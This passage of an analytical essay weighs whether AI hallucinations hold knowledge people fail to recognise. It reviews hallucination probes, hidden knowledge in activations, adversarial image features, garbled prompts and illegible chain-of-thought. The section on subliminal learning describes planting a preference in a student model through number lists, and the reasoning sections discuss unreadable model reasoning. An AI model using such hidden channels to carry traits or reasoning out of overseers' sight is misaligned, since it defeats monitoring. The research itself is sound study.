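Trained probes can do much better. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used logistic regression on three models of about seven billion parameters each, across three data sets, and reached an AUROC of 0.952. Most of the signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. When they removed that direction, detection fell to chance. They limit their claims to a controlled set-up with paired examples, which is easier than everyday use, where questions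 and errors are more varied.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares probes with methods that sample several answers and look for disagreement. Across 12 combinations of models and data sets, the best probe beat the best sampling method by at least 0.367 in AUROC. Since the maximum score is 1, the sampling methods can't have scored above 0.633 in any combination, and in half of them they scored no more than about 0.55. That is close to chance and well below the average for semantic entropy in 2024, so the size of the gap may be due as much to the test conditions as to the probes.

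Researchers ran these probes on small open models because outsiders can't inspect the activations of commercial ones. Anthropic reports a related observation about a more recent commercial model, Claude Opus 5, which in a surprising number of cases confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

In these experiments, a model's internal activity looked different during a hallucination than during a correct answer. This may be evidence that hallucinations don't usually express knowledge. But a probe learns from labels based on what people accept as correct. It may detect the model's uncertainty, or how well an answer matches familiar text, rather than truth. A high score on trivia questions doesn't show that the probe would correctly judge a claim that every expert rejects.

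### Correct answers that models do not give

The best evidence for hidden knowledge comes from questions that models get wrong. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out that recognising an answer as wrong is different from knowing the right one. They therefore tested whether a model's internal activity ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

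One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. It gave almost no probability to "Volvo Buses", the most exact answer. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them. A probe of its activations did so in all eight and ranked "Volvo Buses" first overall.

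Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions and three models, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe showed 40 per cent more knowledge than the best measure based on output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added that answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

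The probe seems unlikely to have favoured the added answer merely because it was unlike the ones the model generated. The researchers had trained the probe with the model's preferred answers as correct examples and less typical samples as incorrect ones, so any bias based on how typical an answer was should have counted against one the model never gave.

Newer and larger models also fail to state facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the article text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two of the questions ran in the opposite direction from the article. For example, a model might correctly say that Oasis played their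 first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which band played its first gig there.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. When models with built-in reasoning reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had missed, but at most 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored. When models could choose from a list, they did as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, so they could recognise answers they had failed to produce.

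In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had more than one token. A random first token made results worse. The hint reveals part of the answer, since the first few letters of a name rule out most other names. But the models could also reach most of the corrected answers by reasoning without the hint, which suggests that they had usually stored them.

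These results and the account by Kalai and colleagues, in which models guess because they never learned the fact, mostly concern different facts, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Wikipedia is a prominent source that developers are likely to include in training, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other text. A private person's birthday, for example, may appear nowhere in the training data. Some hallucinations occur because the model never learned the fact, and others because it failed to retrieve a fact it had stored.

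Models do have hidden knowledge of this kind, but it doesn't support the view that hallucinations express it. In the Volvo example, the hidden knowledge was "Volvo Buses" and the hallucination was "BMW". Readers who rejected "BMW" were right, and the model's activations also indicated that it was wrong. The claim that hallucinations are unrecognised knowledge requires outputs that are correct even though people judge them wrong. None of the hidden knowledge was beyond human understanding either, since the researchers could measure it only with questions whose answers people already knew.

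Probes might still help search for the kind of case defenders need. If a reliable probe rated a rejected statement as true, that would be a reason to test the statement but not to accept it, because probes are trained on human judgements.

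## Patterns that models can use and people cannot see

The unrecognised-knowledge claim assumes that models may detect patterns people can't. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, especially from altered pictures known as adversarial examples. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes the best-known case, in which researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a person to notice and a classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. In another case, a 40-year-old man put on glasses with a printed pattern, and face-recognition software identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 per cent of the time.

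Invisible changes can have a large effect because they add up. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. If a classifier's output depends on a sum over thousands of such numbers, changing each one slightly in the right direction can change the sum a lot.

Researchers first assumed that the network made these mistakes because it had memorised chance details of its training pictures. But a picture altered to fool one classifier often fools another with a different design and different training pictures, and the second often gives the same wrong label. Two networks would be unlikely to memorise the same chance details.

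### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the classifiers share these mistakes because they have learned the same real but fragile patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose the label y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and f averages zero over all the pictures. Then f is useful if it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs, and robust if that remains so after someone makes the most damaging small change, δ, to each picture:

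useful: average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

robust: average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ, with γ > 0

If a measure of ear shape has an average of 0.5 and no invisible change can lower it by more than 0.1, the average stays at 0.4 or above, so the feature is robust. If a faint texture also has an average of 0.5 but an invisible change can lower it by 2, the average can fall to −1.5. The texture then points to the wrong animal, so it is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards the two features equally because they predict the label equally well.

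To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They took a picture, say of a dog, and chose another label for it, say "cat".
3. They altered the pixels slightly until the classifier labelled the picture "cat".
4. They put the picture, which still looked like a dog, into a new training set with the label "cat".
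5. After doing this for the whole collection, they trained a new classifier on the altered pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as relabelling every dog as a cat and every cat as a bird. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

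| Training pictures | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Correct on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would get 10 per cent right. The lowest figure, 43.7 per cent, is the strongest evidence, because under the fixed rule a classifier that learned from what people can see would have learned to call dogs cats and been wrong about every real dog. To do better than chance, the classifier had to rely on the faint alterations. With random labels, a little visible information can leak through, since altering a dog to register as a cat may make it very slightly more like a cat. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that this leak accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

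Preetum Nakkiran showed that not every adversarial example works this way. As Ilyas and colleagues report, he designed alterations that fool one classifier but don't carry over to others, and found that training on them didn't produce a good classifier. Those alterations exploit a quirk of one network and contain nothing useful to another. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that many alterations exploit real features. A person would see no difference between the two kinds of picture, and it took a training experiment to tell them apart.

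The result is good evidence that models detect patterns people miss, at least in photographs, but weaker evidence that those patterns are beyond human comprehension. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features brittle "and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but their definition covers only the brittleness. People can understand some patterns they can't see. For example, many flowers have ultraviolet markings that are invisible to people, but botanists understand them from photographs taken through a filter.

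People may be able to see some of what classifiers respond to. Buckner cites an experiment by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people nonsense images that classifiers label with confidence and asked which label a machine would choose. People beat chance on most of the images. The patterns in these images were visible, unlike the alteration to the panda, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could learn to see what a classifier detects there, but some machine labels that look absurd are closer to human perception than they seem.

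### Grue emeralds

Buckner relates these findings to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Something is "grue" if it is green before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2100, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the observations fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. The second statement implies that emeralds will be blue after that date, and nobody takes it seriously.

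The definition of "grue" includes a date, which makes the word seem artificial, but Goodman argued that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue before 2100 or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before 2100 and bleen afterwards", and would think "green" was the artificial word. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classifying things, and that those habits might be a historical accident.

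W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, suggested that evolution had shaped our habits of grouping things. Ancestors who noticed green things found food and survived, so people are born inclined to group things in ways that have mostly worked. Buckner points out that this defends the familiar categories on practical grounds but doesn't show that unfamiliar ones would fail. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually discard the everyday sense of similarity. Neural networks don't have this evolutionary history, and if their odd features predict better than ours, a follower of Quine should probably be willing to use them.

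Buckner's example is protein folding. When AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, first entered an international competition to predict the shapes of proteins, it beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later work suggested that networks may succeed at this by detecting "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner speculates that these fingerprints resemble the non-robust features in photographs, and he thinks that whether biologists should rely on them depends on the circumstances.

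A grue-like feature can pass every test so far and fail later. Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers that did well on photographs not used in training, but those photographs came from the same collections as the training pictures. A pattern left by shrinking or compressing the files could predict labels throughout a collection and be useless for a photograph of a dog from outside it.

### Signal, noise and artifacts

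Buckner distinguishes three kinds of pattern. Signal reflects the thing being studied, noise is random and predicts nothing, and artifacts come from the method of processing but can still predict well. People debating adversarial examples often consider only signal and noise. The features in the experiment with mislabelled pictures aren't noise, but Buckner's objection is that they could be artifacts rather than signal.

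His main example is a lens flare. The bright discs and streaks in a photograph taken towards the sun reliably show where the sun was and how strongly it was shining. But nobody standing in the scene would have seen the discs, because their shape comes partly from the camera's lens. People aren't misled, since they know what causes a flare. Someone who had never heard of lenses might catalogue the discs as objects in the sky, and might even confirm that they appear on sunny days.

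Human vision produces artifacts too. While living in Germany, Buckner cycled through a forest where sunlight flickering between the trees gave him migraine auras, jagged shapes that spread across the field of vision. He had them nowhere else in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

Dismissing every inscrutable feature as an artifact would be equally hasty. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks uniformly dull to a person may have striking contrasts for another bird. A biologist who ignored those contrasts because people can't see them would fail to understand why a mating display works. But if an instrument detected a pattern, the biologist couldn't tell by looking at the feathers whether it was real, like the contrasts in the plumage, or an artifact, like the lens flare.

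The distinction also depends on what someone wants to know. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so they are part of the intended picture, but a viewer who mistook one for a weapon firing would still have misread the scene.

### Three ways to check a feature

Buckner proposes three checks that could show whether a network's feature that people cannot interpret is an artifact. The first is to trace what causes it. Early image generators left faint checkerboards in their pictures, and these contained information about where the edges of objects usually lie. Engineers traced the checkerboards to the spacing at which the network applied one of its operations, and reduced them by changing that operation. Non-robust features may have several causes. Goh described one kind made of many weak signals that combine into a dependable one, which scientists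 might want to keep. Another kind is a mix of a useful feature and a useless one, and the useful feature would work better alone.

A second check is to compare different methods. Sociologists have no perfect survey to measure others against, so they ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in an answer that keeps coming up. Researchers can likewise train different kinds of network on the same data. If a feature appears in only one kind, it may come from the method rather than the data. But it is hard to know which differences between networks matter, since networks that share a flaw will produce the same misleading result.

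Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used another of Ilyas and colleagues' procedures to make pictures that contained mainly robust features or mainly non-robust ones. They then trained networks on these pictures by four methods. One was supervised learning, which uses labels, as in the original experiment. The other three used no labels, and the network learned to match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. To measure what each network had learned, they trained a simple classifier on its internal activations and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary pictures.

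On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 under every learning method, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. The original work, which used only supervised learning, found nearly equal scores of 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one method of learning.

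The word "real" in their title sets too strict a standard for a feature. A pattern that separates cats from dogs may not help fill in a missing patch of fur, and a network trained to fill in patches would be unlikely to learn it. The comparison does show that the features are useful for only a narrow range of tasks. They still predict labels, as Ilyas and colleagues found, but it is now less plausible that they reveal something important about cats that people have overlooked.

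Buckner's third check is whether intervening on a pattern changes the object itself. A migraine drug could remove the jagged shape from a cyclist's vision, but it wouldn't change the trees. If biologists could use an interaction fingerprint to make a protein fold differently, for instance by working out how much of some helper molecule to add, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint belongs to the protein. Buckner allows that this check may be too strict for sciences that can observe but not intervene. It is also hard to apply to photographs, because altering the pixels changes the label a classifier gives but doesn't change the animal in the photograph.

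### The hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

The unrecognised-knowledge claim is mostly about text, and researchers have found text that means nothing to people but has a definite effect on a model. In 2022, users of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 noticed that it filled signs and speech bubbles with gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked it for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and then used the gibberish in the subtitles as new requests. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that had got into their vegetables.

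A longer string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced insects and other pests. When Daras and Dimakis joined the two strings with the English word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating insects. They inferred that DALL-E 2 had a vocabulary of its own. They also reported that the insect string worked only about half the time, that the bird string sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a different artistic style, and that finding strings that worked took a lot of trial and error.

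Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tried another of Daras and Dimakis's examples, in which two whales talk about food. According to IFLScience's *Text-to-Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*, he had to keep trying before he got readable letters, and they spelled "Evve waeles", which looks like a misspelling of "whales". He thought Daras and Dimakis had been lucky with this example. But "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds every time he tried it, so that result needed an explanation.

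*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) offers a likely explanation. DALL-E 2 breaks an unfamiliar word into tokens, and the first tokens of "Apoploe" are also the first tokens of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names for the swift and weaver bird families. The model had presumably learned from many captioned photographs of both. One of the words Millière made up himself, "Woldenbüchel", produced what looked like a German or Austrian village. A person asked to draw Woldenbüchel might well draw the same thing without having a secret language.

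Word pieces don't fully explain the gibberish. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* notes that removing single letters from it spoiled the pictures in quite specific ways. The article also points out that DALL-E 2 can't reply that it doesn't understand a request, so it always produces a picture. People then choose the most striking pictures to share, and with enough strings and pictures, some will match by chance.

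Even if the bird string had worked perfectly, it would only have been a word for birds, and a word can't be true or false by itself. Daras and Dimakis, not the model, wrote the sentence about birds eating insects.

### Garbled text that models can read

Some garbled text contains whole statements. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, started with readable sentences and searched for unreadable versions that language models could turn back into the originals. They shuffled the words of a sentence, added exclamation marks, and repeatedly swapped single tokens, keeping the swaps that made two small models more likely to reconstruct the sentence. A sentence about a girl collecting starfish became a jumble that included "algebra dinner! absolutely 7", the string "Zwezeichnung" and fragments of computer code.

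They then gave the jumbles to other models, with questions in plain English. One set of texts described things that don't exist, so no model could answer from memory. The other came from easy arithmetic problems. For comparison, they tested the starting point of the search, in which the words were only shuffled among exclamation marks.

| Text given to the model | Questions about invented things | Arithmetic problems |
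|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled versions found by the search | 80% | 54% |

The figures are averages for five models that were not used in the search, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The search had therefore found something that models from different companies could use, not just the two it started with.

Duan and colleagues also investigated how the models do it by deleting one token at a time and measuring how much the model's internal state changed. Words left over from the original sentence mattered most, and most of the other tokens mattered little. In the middle layers of the network, they could see some of the scattered words returning to their proper order. The models apparently needed the question to do this, since their internal state came much closer to the one produced by the original sentence once the question's key words arrived.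 When they ran the search without words from the original, the results were much worse.

A patient person could probably recover some of the starfish problem too, because "7", "starfish", "14" and "arms" all appear in the jumble. The models are much better at ignoring the clutter, but they are still recovering a plain English sentence that someone wrote beforehand.

In another experiment, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers after garbling the instructions. The models did about as well as ones trained on the readable versions. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 54.7 per cent on a broad set of test questions, against 55.7 per cent with readable instructions. But it also scored 51.6 per cent when the instructions were blank, so most of its performance didn't depend on the instructions.

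### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment with open models. They tell one model, the teacher, that it loves wolves, for example, and ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489". They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Then they ask the student to name its favourite animal.

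In one set of tests, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its replies before this training and in up to 50.4 per cent afterwards. No one could find any reference to wolves in the numbers. The teacher's instructions had slightly changed how often it produced each digit, and learning to imitate those digits also changed the student's other answers.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and trains a small correction, so that the new weights are

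W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. For wolves, the effect was absent at rank 2, strongest at rank 32 and much weaker at rank 256. It disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead. The wording around the question mattered too. They had trained the student with a standard opening that told it that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. When they left that opening out of the test, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves only 12.9 per cent of the time.

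This looks very much like an artifact in Buckner's sense, because the pattern in the numbers had an effect only when the numbers were processed in a particular way. That explanation may not cover every case, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in commercial OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Whatever the explanation, the numbers hold information about the teacher's instructions and nothing about wolves, since a teacher told to love some other animal would have produced the same kind of numbers.

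### Reasoning text that makes no sense

Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text usually improves the answers and usually looks like reasoning. If it helped even when it made no sense to people, defenders of the unrecognised-knowledge claim might say that it contained reasoning too advanced to follow.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. One group of models learned only from mazes and their solutions. A second group also saw a record of how a standard search program had explored each maze, square by square. A third group saw the same records shuffled, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

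The models trained only on solutions solved 10.0 per cent of new mazes. Those trained with correct records solved 79.9 per cent, and those trained with wrong records solved 83.3 per cent, although none of the records they wrote was valid for the maze they were solving. On some unfamiliar types of maze, the models trained on wrong records did much better than the others. The researchers knew exactly what the records meant and could check mechanically that they described the maze wrongly, but the records still helped the models.

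Meaningless text can help a language model because every extra token gives the network another round of calculation before it produces an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University got a similar benefit in 2024 by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots. Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on the maze study, compares reasoning text to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, where the words themselves hardly matter.

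Worked solutions do matter for harder problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer, Kambhampati and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school arithmetic problems of up to 15 steps. They left the worked solutions intact, shuffled some of their tokens, or replaced them with solutions to other problems.

| Worked solutions used in training | Correct, up to 15 steps | Correct, exactly 15 steps | Correct, 20 steps |
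|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Shuffled at a rate of 10% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| Shuffled at a rate of 30% | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

A program that always answered "zero" would get about 15 per cent right. The models with irrelevant solutions therefore did well only on short problems, which they could presumably solve without writing down anything useful. Light shuffling did no harm even though it made every solution fail a formal check, probably because the right quantities were still there, just as the key words were still there in the garbled starfish problem. So for long calculations, the text has to contain some information about the problem.

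Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of the sceptical research on AI reasoning. He told Quanta Magazine that some well-known negative results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The models in the maze and arithmetic experiments were tiny, and large commercial models may well depend more on the content of their reasoning. Still, those experiments show that reasoning text can help a model without being valid, so its helpfulness alone is not evidence that it contains an insight.

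Large models also produce garbled reasoning without anyone planning it. A comment on the LessWrong essay *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3, an OpenAI model. This is the closest example here to the advanced but unreadable thought that *AI Slop or Superintelligence?* imagines. The commenter doubts that it is an efficient private language, because an efficient language wouldn't repeat the same word. More likely, o3's style drifted because training rewarded it for correct answers but not for writing like a person.

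For another model, DeepSeek-R1, much of the gibberish seems to have been a technical fault. A researcher who writes as Jozdien had found that R1's reasoning on difficult science questions was often unreadable. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code and the same 100 questions on a different company's copy of R1. An AI judge rated 20.3 per cent of the original reasoning as highly illegible, and none of the new reasoning. The share of correct answers rose from 36.6 to 40.5 per cent. On the questions that originally produced the worst gibberish, the share of wrong answers fell from 78 to 48 per cent.

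Jozdien accepted that the first company had probably set the model up badly, but added that garbled reasoning might still be better than none. The comparison can't rule that out. It does show that R1 didn't need the gibberish, since it got more answers right when its reasoning was readable. The gibberish was probably a result of the bad setup rather than a sign of hidden knowledge.

Readable reasoning has a milder version of the same problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step in a chain of thought affects the chance of a correct answer, and tests whether anyone could tell this from the wording. The text gave a reasonable idea of which steps mattered when the answer was wrong, but hardly any when it was correct.

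### Strings that work without being true

A row of dots can help a model reach an answer without stating anything. Other strings do carry information, but it may not be true. One of the garbled texts that Duan and colleagues made began as the sentence "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." An AI model had invented the company for the experiment, so even a model that decodes the text perfectly recovers only a fictional claim.

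Defenders of the unrecognised-knowledge claim can still cite the mislabelled photographs, where networks used real patterns that people had missed. But the classifiers only used those patterns to assign labels such as "cat", which anybody could check against the picture. The claim about text would need a string that looks senseless but decodes into a statement about the world, one that nobody had put there and that independent evidence confirms.

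## Outputs judged wrong that turned out to be right

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) marked several of an AI model's answers as wrong, then found that the model was right and the mistakes were in their own solutions. The physicists had collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in fields such as gravitation, particle physics and fluid flow. A world expert without AI would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem. They asked for numbers instead of formulas so that a computer could mark the answers and nobody could easily guess them.

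OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, ended with 49 correct answers out of 50. At first it seemed to have made several more errors. Chandra and colleagues took those answers back to the specialists, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

Experts had judged correct output to be wrong, which is half of what the unrecognised-knowledge claim requires. The case doesn't meet the other half, because the specialists could follow the calculations well enough to correct them. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend an existing result.

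Weaker models' failures were usually real errors. GLM 5.3, an open-weights model, solved only 21 of the 50 problems. In one of its failures, it used formulas for five-dimensional spacetime although the problem had four dimensions. A physicist who disagrees with Astra therefore has good reason to redo the calculation, but one who disagrees with GLM has much less. Without web access, though, Astra failed four problems, two of which it wrongly dismissed as impossible.

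The scores are slightly uncertain because each model took the test only once. A mistake that Astra and a specialist both made could also have gone unnoticed, because disagreement prompted the rechecking.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone, but farther from the edge than usual. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37* describes the commentator Michael Redmond placing the stone on his demonstration board and then moving it, as if somebody had entered the move wrongly. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance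 of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo won the game. Hassabis calls move 37 decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But the main developer of KataGo, a more recent Go program, says in the same LessWrong discussion that the move hardly changes stronger programs' assessment of the game, and that other moves were about as good. So the commentators were wrong to think the move was a mistake, but it probably didn't decide the game.

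These later assessments are better evidence than the game's result, since a player can win despite a bad move. They aren't fully independent of AlphaGo, because KataGo also learned by playing against itself and could misjudge some of the same moves.

Move 37 is a better example than the physics answers of something people can use but can't explain. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could really explain the move in words, because it depends on a feel for which positions will turn out well 50 to 100 moves later. Professionals lacked that feel for this kind of position in 2016, though some may have it now after years of practice with Go programs. But top players have always made intuitive moves they couldn't fully justify, and the developer sees move 37 as another of these.

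AlphaGo also made surprising moves that were bad, so move 37 does not show that its strangest moves were its deepest. In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant 78th move, which Google also rated as a 1-in-10,000 choice. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and lost. In the fifth game, its 48th move looked like another mistake, but it won. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a series of match reports, leaves open whether that move was an error or a creative idea. To find out how often such moves were good, researchers would need to list every move that professionals took for a mistake and check each one with a stronger program.

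### Proteins from "network hallucination"

Protein designers use "hallucination" in a different sense. They took it from DeepDream, a Google program that starts with any picture and adjusts it until a neural network sees, for example, a face in it. Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, did something similar in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. They used trRosetta, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, the units that make up its chain:

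1. They generated a random sequence of 100 amino acids. The network predicted the distance between each pair, but only vaguely, because random sequences almost never fold into a definite shape.
2. They changed one amino acid at random and ran the prediction again.
3. They measured how far the predicted distances had moved from a vague background prediction. If p(d) is the predicted probability of distance d and q(d) is its background probability, the measure for one pair is D = Σ p(d) log₂[p(d)/q(d)].
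4. They kept changes that raised D. They also kept some that lowered it, so that the search wouldn't get stuck.
5. They repeated this about 20,000 times for each sequence.

For example, if distances fell into four equally common ranges, a prediction that gave each range 25 per cent would have a D of 0, and one that gave a single range 100 per cent would have a D of 2 bits.

The search produced 2,000 designs. Anishchenko and colleagues put genes for 129 of them into bacteria, and 27 yielded well-behaved proteins whose spectra matched the predicted type of structure. The team worked out the detailed structures of three, and all three were close to the predictions.

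In the Institute for Protein Design's *Deep learning dreams up new protein structures* (2021), Anishchenko calls the proteins "just what a computer dreams up". Nobody had judged them false, although this description makes them sound like a chatbot's inventions. A design is a proposal for a new object, and a laboratory can test the prediction that it will fold. If a chatbot presented one of these sequences as a natural yeast protein, that would be a hallucination in the usual sense, even if the protein folded well.

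People could also understand the designs. Natural proteins are irregular, but these had the tidy helices and short loops of proteins that human experts design. The network had apparently learned some of the same principles as the experts.

A later project shows that a network's confidence can be misleading. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's structure predictor, to design proteins that join into symmetrical groups. They made 150 designs whose structures AlphaFold 2 had predicted confidently. Hardly any dissolved properly, and none had both the right size and the right spectrum. Wicky and colleagues suspect that their search had found the protein equivalent of adversarial images, sequences that scored well with the network but had unrealistic physical properties.

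They then kept the predicted shapes and used another network, ProteinMPNN, to write new sequences for them. Of 96 new designs, bacteria produced 71 in large amounts, and at least 21 formed groups with the right number of chains. Seven crystal structures matched the designs very closely, so the predicted shapes had been sound and the fault was in the first sequences.

A second structure predictor, RoseTTAFold, could have given a warning. It made no confident prediction for most of the original sequences but correctly predicted almost all the new ones. Buckner recommends this kind of comparison between methods for telling real features from artifacts.

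### Predicting neuroscience results

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) argue more directly in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* that a tendency to hallucinate can be useful. Their test, BrainBench, has 200 expert-written questions based on summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Each question pairs the original summary with a version that gives a different result, and the test-taker has to pick the original.

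The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version and counted the one with the lower perplexity as the language model's choice, instead of asking the model for an answer. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4.

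The models averaged 81.4 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 neuroscientists and 50 per cent for guessing. Among people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on a question, the average was 66.2 per cent. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they were also using the background and methods. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the studies.

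The difficulty of a question for models also had little correlation with its difficulty for people (0.15), whereas the correlation between one model and another was 0.75. This is good evidence that models use patterns in the scientific literature that experts miss. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, so models apparently don't need to process text in the order people read it.

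Luo and colleagues suggest that a model's tendency to mix information from many noisy studies causes errors when it recalls facts but is "a virtue" when it forecasts new results. The idea is plausible, but BrainBench doesn't test it, because the models made no statements of their own that could be called hallucinations. A direct test would check whether models that hallucinate more also predict better.

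Generalising from past examples could improve a model's forecasts without making its hallucinations valuable. Experiments on the same brain region tend to have related results, so a model can learn something about a new experiment from earlier ones, whereas knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help it work out someone's birthday.

The neuroscientists could understand both versions of each result, but they couldn't see why a model preferred one. The published version was counted as the right one, though other laboratories fail to reproduce some published results when they repeat the experiment. The models may therefore be partly predicting what neuroscientists publish rather than how brains work.

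### Invented cases and references

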